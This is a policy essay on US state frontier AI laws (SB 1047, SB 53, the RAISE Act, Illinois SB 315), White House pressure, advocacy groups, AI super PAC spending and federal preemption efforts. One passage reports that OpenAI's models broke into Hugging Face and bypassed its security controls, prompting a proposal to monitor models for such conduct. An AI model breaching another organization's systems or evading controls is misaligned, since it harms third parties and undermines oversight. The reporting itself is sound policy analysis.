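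The administration's main financial threat was the condition that Executive Order 14365 had put on broadband money. In Missouri, the possible loss of $900 million became an argument against a bill on AI liability. That bill covered much more than catastrophic risk, but legislators in any state with a large grant could reason the same way about a frontier law. They would be weighing a somewhat lower chance of a disaster that may never happen against the possible loss of a rural internet project that voters already expect.

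It is doubtful that the administration could lawfully withhold all this money, given the limits the Supreme Court set in *NFIB v. Sebelius*. But a state that drops its bill never tests the threat in court. The White House helped stop several bills with conversations, a letter and a funding condition that no court had examined.

The executive order also exempted child safety laws, which left legislators an easier option. MultiState finds that states increasingly chose chatbot rules because they were safer, and Tennessee's bill is a clear example. Utah's HB 286 failed despite its child protection plan, perhaps because the bill also included the frontier duties.

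White House pressure seems to have worked mainly on the president's own party. All three states that passed frontier laws had Democratic governors and legislatures. But no Republican in the Illinois House voted against SB 315, three months after the letter to Utah. A Republican leader who controls a chamber has more to lose by defying a Republican president than does a Republican in the minority, whose vote wouldn't have stopped the bill.

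### OpenAI and "reverse federalism"

OpenAI supports spreading compatible laws from state to state, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism". Once enough states had similar laws, developers would follow them everywhere, and Congress could later write them into federal law. Usually, Congress sets a national standard first and the states fit their laws around it.

This differs from the case OpenAI made against SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI still wants one national standard, but by 2026 it had given up waiting for Congress to go first, or at least had decided that the states could start.

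On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to request changes to the law, which it had opposed as a bill. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, but the bill OpenAI opposed that year must have been SB 1047, since Wiener didn't introduce SB 53 until January 2025.

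OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to prevent models from getting around a company's internal controls.

The request followed a July incident in which OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses of this kind, but OpenAI's definition would have covered this one.

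OpenAI may also have had self-interested reasons for the request. It was already rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in, so a legal duty to monitor might have required little extra work from it while also binding its competitors. Proposing an amendment was also easier than defending the existing law after such an embarrassing failure. Still, the proposal addresses a real gap, and legislators can judge it on its merits.

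One weakness of reverse federalism is that states copy each other's mistakes. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California, so their laws would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in even if they had been in force. If California alone changed its definition, the other two would keep the old one until their legislatures acted. New York might be able to move faster, because its new office could try to issue a rule requiring reports of near misses.

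### Whether the states created a patchwork

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar. Hochul called New York's law part of a "unified benchmark" with California's, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and considers them a de facto national standard. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, complained of "50 different states regulating this in 50 different ways". His complaint has some merit for AI law in general, since state legislatures enacted 99 AI laws in 2024 and 145 in 2025, by The Next Web's count, but hardly any of those laws concern catastrophic risk.

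One test of this is how much extra work the second and third laws create. Suppose that at noon on a Monday in 2028 a large developer learns of a critical safety incident that poses no further danger. It can meet every deadline by sending one report to California, New York and the two Illinois offices that must receive it by noon on Thursday. It can also publish a single safety framework, as long as it has the detail that New York requires, and a single transparency report for each model. Skadden advises developers to work out how to fit Illinois's requirements into any compliance programs they already have for the other two states.

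None of the three laws forbids something that another requires, so a developer can comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. For now, this also means the courts don't have to decide the question about contradictory state rules that the justices left open in the pork case.

The differences between the laws still burden developers. A developer will have to register twice, on different schedules, pay two sets of fees and send summaries of its internal risks to three governments. From 2028, breaking one promise in a safety framework could violate all three laws, with combined penalties of up to $3 million if it is the developer's first violation in each state and $7 million if it is a later one. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls some of New York's provisions "a marked departure" from California's. That description is fair for rulemaking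 in particular, since the New York office could add duties that no other state has. The three states' attorneys general might also disagree about what counts as breaking a framework.

These burdens are fairly small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and so far "patchwork" describes the frontier laws poorly. The term could become more accurate if every new state added a duty of its own, as New York and Illinois did.

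Utah's bill would have added a child protection plan, but it used California's compute threshold, nearly the same revenue threshold and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. The White House probably objected to any state regulation of frontier models, since it offered Fiefia no changes. If inconsistent standards had been its main concern, it could have asked him to follow California's text more closely.

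## Why safety advocates turned to state legislatures

A few nonprofit groups promoted most of the state bills on frontier AI, and one of them, Encode, has worked on bills in at least six states. This looks like what political scientists call *venue shopping*, in which advocates take an issue to the government body most likely to act on it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the idea in the 1990s to help explain why policies that seem settled sometimes change abruptly. In Cairney's summary (*Punctuated Equilibrium*, 2011), a group that lacks influence first tries to persuade the officials who control an issue. If that fails, it looks for a more sympathetic audience, such as a court or another level of government.

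Later research found that advocates choose venues less methodically. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied Canadian forest campaigners and concluded that venue shopping can be experimental, and that groups also choose venues to suit their own needs and identities. Ley and Weber (2015), in *The adaptive venue shopping framework*, describe new groups that learn from their first choices and then switch venues. *Shopping in the political arena* surveyed charter school advocates in three states and found that most favored any venue already working on the issue.

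The original account predicts that AI safety advocates would have tried Washington first, failed, and then gone to the states. The later accounts predict that they would have worked in several places at once, followed openings as they appeared, and repeated whatever succeeded.

### Who sponsored the bills

In California, a legislator authors a bill, but outside organizations can *sponsor* it by helping to develop it and build support. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that co-sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 attended many of the negotiations. She thought outside groups rarely got that much access in other states.

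The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed three co-sponsors of SB 1047: Encode, then called Encode Justice; the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy affiliate of a research nonprofit; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter's account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits them with many of the bill's specifics.

The groups joined for different reasons. Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, because she worried that officials would rely on biased or inaccurate algorithms in areas such as criminal justice. She began to take catastrophic risk seriously only after using ChatGPT. Economic Security California Action wanted the public to share in the benefits of AI, and contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, "some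 kind of deal" combined this plan with the safety groups' proposals. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, referred to Big Tech's "unchecked power" in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that a new group, the Secure AI Project, took the Action Fund's place on SB 53. The people involved changed less than the organizations did. Nick Beckstead, the new group's founder, had been policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, according to his web page, *About Me*. Nathan Calvin, who led much of Encode's work on SB 53, had come from the Action Fund, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*.

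The funding for this work is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that in 2023 Revanur named the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, as Encode's main funders. Beckstead managed grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and later ran another grantmaker, the Future Fund. He presumably knows many of the field's donors, but his career doesn't show who funds the Secure AI Project.

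### Timing of the move

Safety advocates' route to the California legislature seems to have begun informally, without a careful comparison of the states. The Astral Codex Ten post cites a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea for SB 1047 at "A.I. salons" he attended in San Francisco in 2023. The post adds that its author's former girlfriend had once explained AI risk to Wiener. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office, and hadn't known that states had senators. This is one blogger's anecdote, and the blogger doesn't claim that it fully explains the bill.

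| When | In the states | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Wiener introduced SB 1047, which Encode, the Action Fund and Economic Security California Action sponsored | Commerce had sent developers its mandatory survey 12 days earlier |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduced SB 53, which the Secure AI Project sponsored with Encode and Economic Security California Action | Trump revoked Biden's order 13 days later |
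| June 2025 | New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Encode sponsored | Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws |
| Early 2026 | Encode and the Secure AI Project were involved in efforts in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah | The White House was urging Republican legislators to drop frontier bills |
| May 2026 | Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 | The White House prepared an order on voluntary testing, then postponed it |

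SB 1047 doesn't fit well with the original theory that safety advocates turned to the states because they were shut out of Washington. In early 2024 Washington was unusually active on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order addressed many of the advocates' concerns. But Congress had passed no statute, so advocates had reason to want something more durable than the order.

The theory fits better from 2025, when advocates lost a White House that shared their worries. Even then, SB 53 was introduced before Trump revoked Biden's AI order, though two months after he won the election. The states got more attention that July because the Senate rejected a ban on enforcing state AI laws. The following week, Drew wrote in *Two State AI Laws to Watch* that "all eyes" were on state legislatures, and named Encode as a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Later that month, Tech Brew's *What to expect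 from state AI bills* (2025) reported that observers agreed the path to AI regulation was through the states.

### The reasons advocates gave

Advocates most often said that Congress wouldn't act. In his 2024 letter to the House Democrats who opposed SB 1047, Gandhi described Congress as "mired in gridlock" on AI. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*, an opinion piece on the New York State Senate's website, argued that the real alternative to a patchwork of state laws was almost no lasting federal law, because executive orders aren't permanent. Biden's reporting duty, for example, was created by executive order and didn't last.

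Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member behind the RAISE Act, said states could also adapt faster. He told TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025) that New York had passed about 774 bills in 2023 while Congress passed 27. Bill counts aren't a good measure of speed on a difficult subject, since many state bills are small or local. The time it took to enact the frontier laws is a better one. SB 53 went from introduction to signature in under nine months, but almost 23 months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. The RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it. These timelines are slow by the standards of AI development, though still faster than Congress.

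California was also home to many AI developers. After the veto of SB 1047, its sponsors pointed out that 32 of the 50 companies on *Forbes*'s list of top AI companies were based there (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). A state can more easily investigate a company whose offices and employees are nearby. Advocates also campaigned in New York and Illinois, which mattered more as markets. A developer could move its headquarters out of California, but it would lose many customers if it withdrew its models from New York. When SB 53 passed, MultiState (2025) already expected aligned rules in New York and Illinois.

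Some advocates hoped that one law would lead to others. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the RAISE Act's two sponsors in the legislature, Gounardes and Bores, cited the law as proof that safeguards were possible and urged New York to act (*Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). Baumgartner and Jones explain why this can work in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*. Politicians prefer to spend time on issues that have a chance of success, so a win in one place can attract effort elsewhere even if nobody has changed their mind about the problem. They cite welfare reform, in which states led and others copied them until national policy changed.

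Congress may not follow the states' lead, though. Weinberg argues in *States should be allowed to regulate AI because realistically Congress won't* that state laws give Congress both a blueprint and an incentive. But his precedent, privacy, is discouraging. Congress had still not passed a general privacy law when he wrote, and Weinberg, who heads DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, says state privacy laws don't go nearly far enough.

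Revanur acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that many companies were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, so requiring them might not change much. She saw a larger benefit in "building regulatory capacity" in wealthy states that could act quickly if the federal government didn't. *The $100 Million Tell*, a strategy post on Substack, makes a similar argument to people who expect transformative AI this decade. It calls waiting for a sweeping federal law close to negligent and treats state laws as a hedge. The hedge only works if states use the time to hire people who understand the technology.

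### Objections and replies

Advocates who want lasting rules have good reason to focus on Congress. A federal statute would cover the whole country and survive a change of president, and Congress rarely repeals its own laws but can override state laws at any time. Published replies tend to question whether a good federal law is available. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that critics should reject state bills only if they can describe a better law and have reason to expect it from Congress. It also argues that a random bill from Congress would probably be worse than SB 1047 or RAISE. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants states to wait, but it doesn't show that a small advocacy group should assign most of its staff to state legislation.

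Critics also doubt that states have the expertise. A Lawfare article asked how legislators like Wiener could weigh safety against the health of a strategically important industry without access to classified intelligence. Revanur conceded much of this, telling 80,000 Hours that states are often short of experts and less able than the federal government to protect developers' secrets. Encode has therefore tried to stay involved after laws pass, including on whether the offices enforcing them hire experts. A nonprofit can recommend people for these jobs, but it can't give them security clearances or fund their salaries from the state budget.

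The objection is more serious for SB 1047 than for SB 53, because judging whether a company took reasonable care requires more technical skill than checking whether it kept its promises. Advocates may have made their second bill easier for a state to enforce partly by asking less of developers.

Safety advocates also risk losing everything they have won in the states if Congress preempts state laws. Revanur replies that a broad coalition has so far prevented this. It includes religious conservatives, mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, and performers worried about voice cloning. She said the latest preemption fight was Encode's third, and that a colleague held monthly calls to coordinate hundreds of allies. She acknowledged that it is easier to unite people against something than behind a shared proposal. This may be the coalition's main weakness. If Congress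 offered strong protections for children in exchange for displacing state laws on frontier AI, some coalition members might reasonably accept.

State laws could also make preemption more attractive if Congress copied a weak one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an ally of Encode, warned of this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), citing the conclusion of California's expert report that "transparency alone is insufficient". Under ceiling preemption, a compromise that advocates had accepted as a first step in California would become the most any state could require.

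The California and New York bills got weaker during negotiations. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that supporters of the California bill had to give up independent audits, which she considered central to the original proposal. In New York, Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Encode responds that each state win makes the next easier, and that Illinois adopted the audits California had dropped, according to Qureshi's (2026) summary of the interview. Encode lists SB 315 among its wins on its website. However, Illinois is only one case, and legislators in Utah and Tennessee couldn't pass even the basic duties.

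Right after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its supporters argued about whether to compromise. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post, urged them to split the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency. He also warned them against joining unions and other critics of technology in a general "anti-AI" movement. The post replied that supporters had already weakened SB 1047 considerably and that the big companies had ignored the concessions. Ball was roughly right about the bill, since Newsom signed a narrower one a year later. But to defend that law from Congress, advocates then needed something like the broad alliance Ball had warned against.

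The campaigns also provoked opposition. By 2026 a super PAC opposed to AI regulation had raised $125 million. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin, and a sheriff's deputy served him while he was having dinner with his wife. That dispute concerned Encode's opposition to OpenAI's corporate restructuring, not a state bill, but it showed how hard an argument with a large developer can be on a small nonprofit. In Republican states, opponents could easily attack the groups for their liberal funders and staff, as the Washington Examiner did.

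*Shift resources to advocacy now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that fear of backlash can't justify doing no advocacy at all, and that working with both parties shouldn't backfire. A California poll offers some support for this. It used wording both sides had agreed on and found 62% in favor of SB 1047 and 25% against, according to a post on Astral Codex Ten. Most respondents probably hadn't thought much about the bill, though, so support might not have survived an expensive campaign against it.

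The charge that the groups neglected Washington is weaker. The CAIS Action Fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, was once a chief of staff on Capitol Hill, according to the group's *Action Fund Team*. Encode Justice's *What We Do* lists SB 1047 alongside two federal projects: a provision on AI in nuclear weapons systems in the fiscal year 2025 defense bill, and legislation to authorize the AI Safety Institute. But neither federal project would have required a developer to make its models safer, and the nuclear provision concerned the government's own systems.

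### How much of this was a plan

Revanur's description is closer to Pralle's account than to the original theory. She told 80,000 Hours that Encode takes "a lot of swings" without knowing which will succeed, and summed up its approach as "if you do everything, you will win". A group that follows this rule tries both Congress and the states, and puts more effort into whichever responds.

The state work became more deliberate over time. Revanur credits the SB 1047 campaign with preparing legislators, building a relationship with Wiener's office and getting Newsom's attention, and thinks SB 53 might not have passed in the same form without it. The influence of Newsom's post-veto expert group on SB 53 supports her view, though it is a convenient view to take of a defeat. By 2026 the groups had taken similar proposals to states with very different politics, probably by design.

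Opponents shopped for venues too. OpenAI, for example, went from favoring Washington in 2024 to "reverse federalism" in 2026.

Some legislators saw state law as a second choice. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's HB 286, told a panel in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress hadn't acted, as reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states should keep matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. By that division, much of his own bill covered matters for the federal government. He still plans to bring it back in Utah's next session because he isn't confident that Congress will pass a comprehensive law within a year.

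## Election spending against legislators who sponsor frontier AI bills

Several legislators who sponsored frontier AI bills ran for higher office in 2026. Two networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, spent well over $100 million on that year's elections. Most of it went through *super PACs*, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Super PACs typically buy their own advertisements for or against a candidate.

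### The two networks and their donors

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them, according to the *Leading the Future* page of Citation Needed's campaign filings tracker. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones.

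The Leading the Future network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money for affiliated nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors. Its lead committee reported receipts of only $50.3 million in its federal filing for the same period (Leading the Future 2026). By late November 2026, the tracker showed $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs and $37.3 million spent directly for or against candidates in 50 races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

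Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given it $20 million in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). By late September, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* put Anthropic's share at half of the $80 million, which implies a second gift of about $20 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million.

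*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending the company's money on elections. This condition may make less difference than it appears to, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for general advertising about AI policy and leave more of its other donors' money for candidates. Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, that money came from donors whose names it doesn't have to publish.

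Meta set up a super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Spending on state races is harder to add up because committees report it to state agencies rather than the Federal Election Commission. The best available figure comes from the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, which told Arizona Capitol Times (2026) in August that more than $20 million in AI money, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state-level races. The money was concentrated in eight states, including California and Illinois but not New York or Utah. This spending most directly affects the legislatures that write frontier AI laws, but the total doesn't show whether any of it targeted sponsors of frontier AI bills.

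### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, the Assembly member behind New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat that Representative Jerry Nadler was leaving. In November 2025, Leading the Future named him its first target. Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores was far from leading a crowded field at the time.

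Think Big spent $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries that year.

According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the attack ads focused on Bores's former job at the data analysis company Palantir and did not mention his support for AI safety. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's backers, co-founded Palantir. The supporter may have overstated how far the ads avoided AI, because Gold contrasted the network's first ad against Bores with one for a Texas Republican that never mentioned AI directly.

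Both networks often ran ads about subjects other than AI. In Oregon, for example, a super PAC with AI money ran an ad praising Representative Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma", according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). An ad like this can help a candidate win, but the result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI regulation.

Bores's opponents also criticized him over the money spent on his behalf. In a June debate, his fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to his tech backers, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of AI companies had also given to Bores's own campaign. An earlier copy of Transformer's tracker listed $186,000 from people at Anthropic and $57,500 from people at OpenAI, whose president was helping to fund the campaign against him.

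Bores finished second to Lasher on June 23, 2026, and blamed AI "oligarchs" for his loss. But Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had lifted him to within a few thousand votes of winning.

Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores better known, but his explanation leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent on Bores, which could have raised Bores's support even without a backlash. The campaigns' own polling doesn't settle the matter. Earlier in the race, both sides gave Transformer polls that they said showed their ads working, with starkly different results, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

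According to AI Directory, Michael Bloomberg's super PAC had also spent about $4.3 million on the race by early June, more than either of the AI-funded committees the directory listed had reported by then.

Lasher's record makes his nomination even harder to interpret as a defeat for AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the law that had made Bores a target of Leading the Future, which spent $8.2 million on the race. He had also campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centers. A voter who cared only about frontier AI rules would have had little reason to prefer either man.

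### Scott Wiener and Doug Fiefia

Two other sponsors of frontier AI bills won their races in 2026. One was Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a US House seat in November. The Public First network gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Leading the Future seems to have spent little or nothing directly against Wiener. In Citation Needed's figures, it spent the same amount against Bores as against all candidates combined, to the nearest $100,000. None of the eight candidates it spent the most on was running in California, so it also seems not to have spent heavily on helping Wiener's opponents.

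Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's HB 286, ran for the state Senate against Dan McCay, the Republican incumbent, who had objected to the bill. Fiefia won the primary 69.5% to 30.5% on the same day Bores lost. Axios reported that he had campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs".

There is no sign that AI super PACs spent money in Fiefia's race. They had, however, put more than $1.3 million into Utah's congressional primaries by early June, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard* (2026). FOX 13's *Super PACs fuel record midterm spending* names only congressional candidates as beneficiaries of super PAC television ads in the state. The station counted only ads on the four main network affiliates, so it could have missed a smaller mail or online campaign.

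| Sponsor | Race in 2026 | AI super PAC money against | AI super PAC money in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | US House, Democratic primary | $8.2 million | About $15 million | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, California | US House | Little or none from Leading the Future | $3 million to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah | State Senate, Republican primary | None known | None known | Won by 39 points |

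The three races in the table can't establish that sponsors lose when the industry attacks them and win when it doesn't. Bores was an outsider when the spending began, had more AI money behind him than against him, and faced an opponent with similar views. Fiefia's voters were Utah Republicans, who may have had other reasons to replace McCay.

The networks also choose their races, so their win rates are weak evidence of what their money did. When NDTV Profit made its count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won, and two races were undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates had won. Leading the Future's win rate was much higher, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. It spent about $5 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina in a competitive general election, and she lost in a year that went badly for Republicans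 generally. Estimating the effect of the money would require many similar races in which the groups hadn't decided where to spend based on who was likely to win.

### Whether the spending deterred other legislators

The campaign against Bores came too late to stop the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the final version three months before the primary, and Bores's defeat didn't affect it. Leading the Future largely left Wiener alone, though he was at least as important a sponsor. This suggests that removing sponsors wasn't its only aim, although it may simply have thought Bores was easier to beat.

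The super PACs may also have wanted to make an example of him. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, thought a single junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she said the super PACs were largely "sending a message to other candidates". Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, accused Leading the Future of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating the industry at all, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

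After Bores lost, Leading the Future's co-founder Josh Vlasto told Axios that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Zac Moffatt, one of its strategists, told Fox News that it supported "pro-innovation candidates". Public First says it wants stronger safeguards, while some critics suspect that Anthropic is promoting rules that would help its own business. Despite their ads against each other, both networks accept some guardrails, including protections for children online, according to a CNBC article reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office.

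State legislatures showed few signs of being deterred by the spending in 2026. No member of the Illinois House voted against SB 315 in May, even though Leading the Future had already spent more than $2 million on congressional primaries in the state. On June 16, a week before Bores lost, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reported. California enacted its two bills on AI auditors in September.

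Some legislators abandoned or narrowed frontier bills that year, but the known cases in Utah and Tennessee followed pressure from the White House. No legislator is on record as dropping a frontier bill out of fear of a super PAC. This is weak evidence against deterrence, because a legislator who privately decides that a bill isn't worth facing a multimillion-dollar campaign won't introduce it and has no reason to explain why. Any effect may show up in the 2027 sessions as fewer or weaker bills, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of federal pressure.

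Legislators may also worry about being too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group, spent more than $1 million against a California Democrat and a Montana Republican, who both lost. Leading the Future had supported the Republican, Aaron Flint. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters more than pro-AI spending.

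The campaign against Bores also cost Leading the Future donations. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. According to UA.News, the network also favored primaries because it thought its ads did more there to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI. It ended the cycle with just over $20 million, enough for another campaign on the scale of the one against Bores.

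### Moving the decision to Congress

Leading the Future could gain much more from a single federal law than from defeating sponsors one at a time, since it could displace the laws of every state. The network's spending is more consistent with seeking such a law than with targeting individual legislators. It spent more than three times as much supporting congressional candidates as opposing Bores.

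Helping candidates win doesn't guarantee their votes. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who benefited from about $1.1 million of the network's spending, called for "federal guardrails" after the election. That is compatible with a national framework but doesn't promise light regulation. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds in the Florida governor's race, and Public First Action supported him too. Before he won, Donalds came out in favor of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed.

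NDTV Profit points out that a determined group can block or dilute a bill in Congress more easily than it can pass one. This helps an industry that wants to prevent new federal duties, but Leading the Future needs Congress to act to remove the state laws already in force. After the election, its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, warned supporters of regulation that no AI bill could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A bill to override state laws would ordinarily need 60 votes too.

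## Washington's attempts to override state laws

Since 2025, members of Congress and the Trump administration have tried to override state AI laws in two ways. Some attempts would have stopped states from regulating AI without creating any federal duty, while others would have replaced state rules with federal ones. California's SB 53 was the only state frontier AI law in force in 2026, so an override without a federal replacement would have left developers with no general statutory duty on catastrophic risk.

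### The ten-year moratorium

The 2025 budget bill's proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws was potentially the most powerful of these attempts, because it would have been a federal statute.

States could have challenged the moratorium under the anti-commandeering doctrine. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order state legislatures not to pass a law. A valid preemption provision has to regulate private parties or give them rights, and a bare ban on state enforcement comes close to failing that test. But the Court also treated a 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline prices as valid, because it effectively gave airlines a right to set their own. The states would probably have lost, because a court could have read the moratorium as giving AI companies a similar right.

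The question never reached a court, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove the provision. It was part of a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority, so the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold doesn't explain its defeat. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the opponents. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, since senators who liked the ban had little reason to vote to keep it once it was going to lose.

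Governor Newsom signed SB 53 90 days after the vote. If the moratorium had passed, California couldn't have enforced its new law until 2035.

Republicans tried again that November. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that lawmakers were seeking support for new language to block states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but the final bill did not include it.

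### An executive order with two threats

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order couldn't repeal a state law, so it relied on lawsuits and money.

A new AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department was responsible for the lawsuits. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with a federal one, which would be difficult with a transparency law like SB 53. Colorado was the main test of the strategy. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's AI Act, but Colorado replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled, so the administration got no precedent to use elsewhere.

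The financial threat was that states with "onerous" AI laws would lose the part of their federal broadband grants that doesn't pay for building networks. The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to identify those laws, and it missed the deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*.

The delay may have helped the administration, because a state that only fears being listed has little to challenge in court. MultiState reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI legislation in 2026. It had already become an argument against the liability bill in Missouri.

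Other states kept passing AI laws. New York finished its RAISE Act 16 days after Commerce missed the deadline, and Illinois enacted SB 315 that summer. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association had asked for a veto (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The order therefore discouraged some new bills but did not remove any frontier law.

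### The March framework and the FTC's proposal

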